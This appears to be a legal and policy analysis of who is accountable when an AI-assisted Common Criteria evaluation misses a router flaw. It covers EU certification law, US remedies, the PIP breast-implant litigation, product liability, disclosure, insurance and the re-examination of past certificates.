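If the laboratory, its AI tool and the certifier all miss the same flaw, the router receives a certificate it should not have. Asking who is accountable can then mean four things: who did the work, who signed for the result, whom an authority can punish, and who pays for the harm. In the EU the answers look like this:

| Party | Work | Signature | Penalty | Payment for harm |
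|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Tests, analyses, assigns verdicts | Approves the drafts | Loss of role or job | Rarely, because employers normally answer for their staff |
| Laboratory | Supervises the evaluation, validates the tool | Evaluation Technical Report (ETR) | Loss of accreditation or authorisation, fines | To the developer under contract, to outsiders where national law allows |
| Certification body | Reviews the ETR and decides | Certificate | Much the same as the laboratory | Similar, though the state may pay for a public body |
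| Developer (the "manufacturer" in EU law) | Builds the router, writes the evidence | Statement of commitments | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate, fines | To customers under contract, to injured people under product liability law |
| AI provider | Supplies the model | Nothing | None under certification law | To the laboratory under contract, usually up to a low limit |

Certifying authorities have almost no power over the AI provider, even though it may generate most of the text behind a verdict. Article 58 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), the Cybersecurity Act, lets national authorities audit laboratories, certification bodies and certificate holders, but does not mention their software suppliers. Point 9 of the Act's annex makes a laboratory fully responsible for tasks that others perform on its behalf, requires a written agreement with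 any subcontractor and forbids intermediaries. It is unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as subcontracting. If it does, a laboratory that buys access through a reseller may be breaking the ban on intermediaries.

### Who may issue a certificate in the EU

Accredited certification bodies, including private ones, issue certificates at the "substantial" level under Article 56(4) of the Act. Only the national cybersecurity certification authority may issue them at the "high" level under Article 56(6), unless it approves each certificate that another body issues or gives that body a general delegation. Article 4 of the European Commission's EUCC regulation equates "substantial" with AVA_VAN components 1 and 2, and "high" with components 3 to 5. EUCC article numbers here refer to the 2024 text, which the Commission has since amended.

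Article 9 of the EUCC sets the conditions for issuing a certificate. The laboratory and the certification body must both finish their work without objection, and the certification body must verify that the ETR is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. A certifier who accepted a bad report therefore cannot simply blame the laboratory. The developer also signs commitments, including to supply complete and correct information and to sell only products strictly identical to the certified one.

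### Duties after a flaw appears

Most of the duties fall on the developer at first:

1. It records the potential vulnerability and analyses the impact on the certified product (Articles 33 and 34).
2. If the flaw probably affects conformity, it reports to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay (Article 35). Article 56(8) of the Act contains a similar duty.
3. If it can repair the flaw, it proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate (Article 36).
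4. If the assumed attacker can exploit the flaw and no repair is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate (Article 35(6)).

A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a total of one year (Article 30). The certificate stays valid during a suspension, but the developer must stop advertising it and must tell purchasers that it is suspended and why.

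A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, also requires developers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. These reporting obligations took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

None of this helps if nobody has noticed the flaw. Article 25 of the EUCC requires authorities to check at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose at random, the chance of picking a given certificate at least once in five years would be

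1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 18%.

Authorities choose which certificates to review based on risk, so one for a router used in government networks may be more likely to be chosen. The weakness is that the authority asks the body that issued the certificate to carry out the review, with help from the laboratory involved. If both missed a flaw the first time because they trusted the same AI tool, they could easily miss it again.

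### Complaints, courts and penalties

Under Article 63 of the Act, anyone can complain about a certificate. For a router certified at the "substantial" level, the complaint goes to the certification body that issued the certificate, which therefore judges a complaint about its own work. If a private body issued a "high" certificate, complaints about it go to the national authority.

Article 64 adds a right to go to court. It clearly protects a developer whose application a certification body wrongly refused. A buyer's position is weaker, because the improperly issued certificates the article mentions are those "held by those natural and legal persons" who bring the case. But a buyer can still sue if the body fails to act on their complaint. Member states set the penalties, which Article 65 requires only to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

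Whether these rules work is still unknown. The EUCC has applied only since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) covers 2019 to 2023, before the scheme applied, and acknowledges gaps in the data on the uptake and impact of certification schemes.

The Act may soon change. The Commission proposed replacing it in January 2026, and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, mentions new rules on issuing certificates, including those at the "high" level. *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June* (Tar, 2026) reported that Cyprus planned to present a compromise on certification before Ireland took over the Council presidency. The bill was still in the legislative procedure in July, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).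 *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in early December governments dropped a plan to designate whole countries as risks. No final law appears to exist yet, so the 2019 Act still applies.

Under Article 15 of the proposal, as published by the Council of the EU, ENISA would provide testing tools for conformity assessment. The article does not mention AI. But if ENISA supplied an AI tool that missed a flaw, a public agency would share responsibility for the error, and many laboratories would probably make the same error at once.

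### The United States and the CCRA

The United States relies more on controlling the laboratories and its list of approved products. NIAP can give a laboratory penalty points, but the United States appears to have no equivalent of the EU's complaint procedure for buyers.

Suing NIAP for damages would be hard. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against the US government but excludes those arising from misrepresentation, which would probably include a claim over a wrong certificate. Laboratories are private companies without this protection. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher that had given the shoes its seal of approval. But she was physically injured, and US courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

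The government has a stronger remedy when it is the buyer. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover three times its losses from a supplier that knowingly deceived it. Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had sold public agencies video surveillance software with known security flaws. An evaluator's honest mistake or an AI tool's error would not be enough to establish liability under the Act.

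Under its own terms, the CCRA is not legally binding and gives no rights to outsiders such as buyers. Its standard certificate wording also excludes any warranty by the issuing body or by anyone who recognises the certificate. A Japanese buyer of a router certified in Canada is therefore unlikely to have a claim against Japan's scheme for having recognised the certificate. National law determines whether such wording also protects a negligent laboratory.

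### What the breast-implant cases suggest

The best-known European litigation against a certifier concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer PIP had approval to use a medical-grade gel but filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system. When the fraud came to light in 2010, PIP went bankrupt, and patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

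One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. The certifier had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never examined its business records or had the implants tested. The German court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of certifiers. In case C-219/15, decided in February 2017, the Court held that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

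The Court also held that certifiers are involved to protect patients, but that national law decides whether patients can claim damages from a certifier at fault. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had ignored such evidence. In another case in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal went further in 2021 and found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

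These rulings carry over only partly to Common Criteria certificates. Medical devices need certification before anyone may sell them, while Article 56(2) of the Cybersecurity Act makes certification voluntary unless another law requires it. Router buyers' losses are also mostly financial, and many legal systems compensate these less readily than injury. However, Article 2 of the Act defines cybersecurity as protecting the users of systems and other people affected by threats. A buyer could therefore argue that the Act, like medical device law, exists to protect people outside the contract. No court appears to have decided this question for a Common Criteria certificate.

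The duty to act on evidence seems to be the part that transfers best, and AI makes it more important. An AI tool produces warnings and logs, so a laboratory will more often hold evidence that something is wrong. These records can support an honest laboratory, but they would help the claimant if the tool flagged the flaw and the evaluator dismissed the warning without looking. Laboratories should not keep fewer records in response, because a missing log is also hard to defend.

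### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write it into national law. The directive expressly counts software as a product, however it is delivered, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Its recitals name AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers.

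If someone exploits a vulnerability that makes a router defective, the manufacturer remains liable for the full damage. It can also be liable for failing to supply security updates within its control. A voluntary certificate is not a defence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a likely defect or causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

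But only natural persons can claim under this directive, so a company cannot use it to recover lost sales. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used professionally.

The directive also covers products, not services, so it does not make a laboratory or certification body liable for a negligent evaluation. However, its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a laboratory that builds its own AI tool might qualify. An injured person would still have to prove that the tool was defective and caused the injury, which would be difficult because the flaw was already in the router. A claim against an AI provider would face the same difficulty. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on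 civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### A missed flaw, from the tool to the customer

Suppose the router has a maintenance interface that accepts commands without a login for two minutes after each restart. The developer describes it only in an appendix to the functional specification. The laboratory's AI tool drafts a list of interfaces, but its search does not return the appendix, so the list omits the maintenance interface. A port scan also misses the interface because it runs after the two minutes have passed. The evaluator confirms every citation in the draft and approves it, and the certifier accepts the ETR. A year later, attackers use the interface to shut down a private clinic. The clinic loses €2 million, and a delayed operation leaves a patient with lasting injuries.

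| Party | What it knew | What it could have checked | What it would answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | That its model makes mistakes, but nothing about this router | The model's general performance | Its contract with the laboratory |
| Evaluator | That the list came from a tool | The full specification, by text search | An explanation, and possibly discipline at work |
| Laboratory | The tool's measured miss rate and the evaluator's workload | Whether the tool read appendices | The wrong verdict and the tool |
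| Certification body | The ETR, including the AI use declared in it | The list, against the developer's documents | Its own review under Article 9 |
| Developer | That the interface existed | Whether it needed a login | The flaw |
| Clinic | The certificate and the public report | Its own network's defences | Part of its loss, if it was careless |

The patient has the best claim, which is against the developer under the new directive, provided the router went on sale after the directive began to apply. The clinic has to rely on its purchase contract or on national negligence law. To win against the laboratory, the clinic would have to show that the laboratory owed it a duty and caused the loss by breaching that duty. If the laboratory had validated the tool on documents with appendices, it might well have a defence. If staff knew that the tool skipped appendices and kept using it, the case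 would resemble the one the EU Court described, in which a certifier has evidence of a problem and does nothing.

Lawsuits alone will not make laboratories careful enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a check saves a laboratory €5,000 per evaluation and adds a 1% chance of a wrong pass that costs customers €2 million. The expected harm to customers is €20,000. If they recover their loss from the laboratory in only one case in twenty, its expected liability is €1,000, so it still gains €4,000 on average by skipping the check. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the possible loss of accreditation.

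If the laboratory did not disclose that it had used AI, the certifier had less reason to look for a missing interface. More of the blame then shifts to the laboratory, although Article 9 requires a check against the evidence whoever wrote the report. If the scheme requires laboratories to name their tools, hiding one is itself a breach. If the evaluator hid the tool from the laboratory, the laboratory is still accountable to outsiders and would have to explain why its controls failed.

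An evaluator working alone might also have missed the appendix, so non-disclosure does not prove that AI caused the clinic's loss. The worst consequence of non-disclosure is that, without a record of AI use, nobody can tell which other certificates depend on the same faulty search.

### Whether the signature means anything

Critics of human sign-off argue that a person without the time or means to check a result does not control it, and that the signature only determines whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had also criticised how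 Uber supervised its drivers.

An evaluator who has to approve 60 drafts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. Naming that evaluator in the report adds no security and may do harm by letting the laboratory's managers feel protected.

The usual view is that an identifiable person has to make the certification decision. A developer who appeals against a failed evaluation needs a person who can explain the result, and a buyer who reports a flaw needs a body with the power to withdraw the certificate. A model can generate an explanation, but it cannot give evidence in court or hold a licence that an authority could revoke.

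Both arguments are right because they concern different kinds of accountability. Appeal and correction require a named decision-maker with real authority. Punishment should go to whoever set the workload and chose the tool, usually the laboratory's management. The Act's annex supports this division. It requires that the people who carry out assessments have adequate authority (point 12) and be free from pressure that could influence their judgement (point 8), and that neither their pay nor top management's depend on the number or results of assessments (point 14). A laboratory that gives evaluators eight minutes per draft arguably breaches these rules even if no one has yet missed a flaw. Accreditation assessors should therefore ask how often evaluators have refused to sign and what happened to them afterwards.

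### Disclosure, contracts and insurance

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Article 10(4) of the EUCC already requires the ETR and the public certification report to indicate the evaluation methods used, so a statement about the use of AI would fit there. UKAS and its German counterpart also note that laboratories may need to update their public information to tell potential customers about the use of AI in evaluations. A sentence such as "AI tools may have been used" would be useless unless it also identified the model and the verdicts that relied on it.

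Contracts with AI providers will rarely cover much of a loss, because commercial software terms often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. A laboratory that pays €5,000 a year could recover about €5,000 of the clinic's €2 million. It should instead try to get a contract that requires the provider to report known defects and model changes promptly, which takes the provider little effort.

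Insurance is more useful to victims. Point 15 of the annex requires laboratories and certification bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state bears the liability, but sets no minimum amount. A policy may also exclude harm involving AI. In the United States, standard wording available since January 2026 lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A laboratory should get written confirmation that its professional insurance covers AI-assisted work. Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, unless the insurer asks for validation results and charges more when they are poor.

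### Re-examining past certificates

When someone discovers that the tool skips appendices, other certificates come into doubt. Article 31 of the EUCC covers such cases if a laboratory or certification body has broken its obligations. The national authority identifies the certificates that may be affected, notifies their holders, and can order new evaluation work from the same laboratory or another one. The certification body then maintains or withdraws each certificate, and can issue a new one where appropriate.

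Article 31 covers only breaches. A laboratory may have validated its tool properly and still discover a defect later. It would then have to re-examine its earlier results under ISO/IEC 17025, and the certification body could review the certificates under Article 13, which allows a review for any justified reason. But no rule in the EUCC expressly obliges the national authority to start a search because a tool was defective. The Commission should extend Article 31 to cover that case.

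The AI record determines how much work a re-examination takes. Suppose the laboratory completed 60 evaluations while it had the faulty tool. The records show that it used the tool to list interfaces in 40 of them, and that 12 of those had specifications with appendices. An evaluator can read those appendices in a few days. Without the records, the laboratory has to reopen all 60 evaluations.

The people who do this should not use the same model and should ideally work for another laboratory. They should start with certified components that many other products depend on. Article 31 does not specify who pays. The original laboratory should pay because it chose the tool, but a bill for 60 evaluations could bankrupt a small laboratory and would give every laboratory a reason to conceal defects. Authorities could weaken that incentive by being lenient with laboratories that report defects promptly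 and making concealment grounds for losing authorisation.
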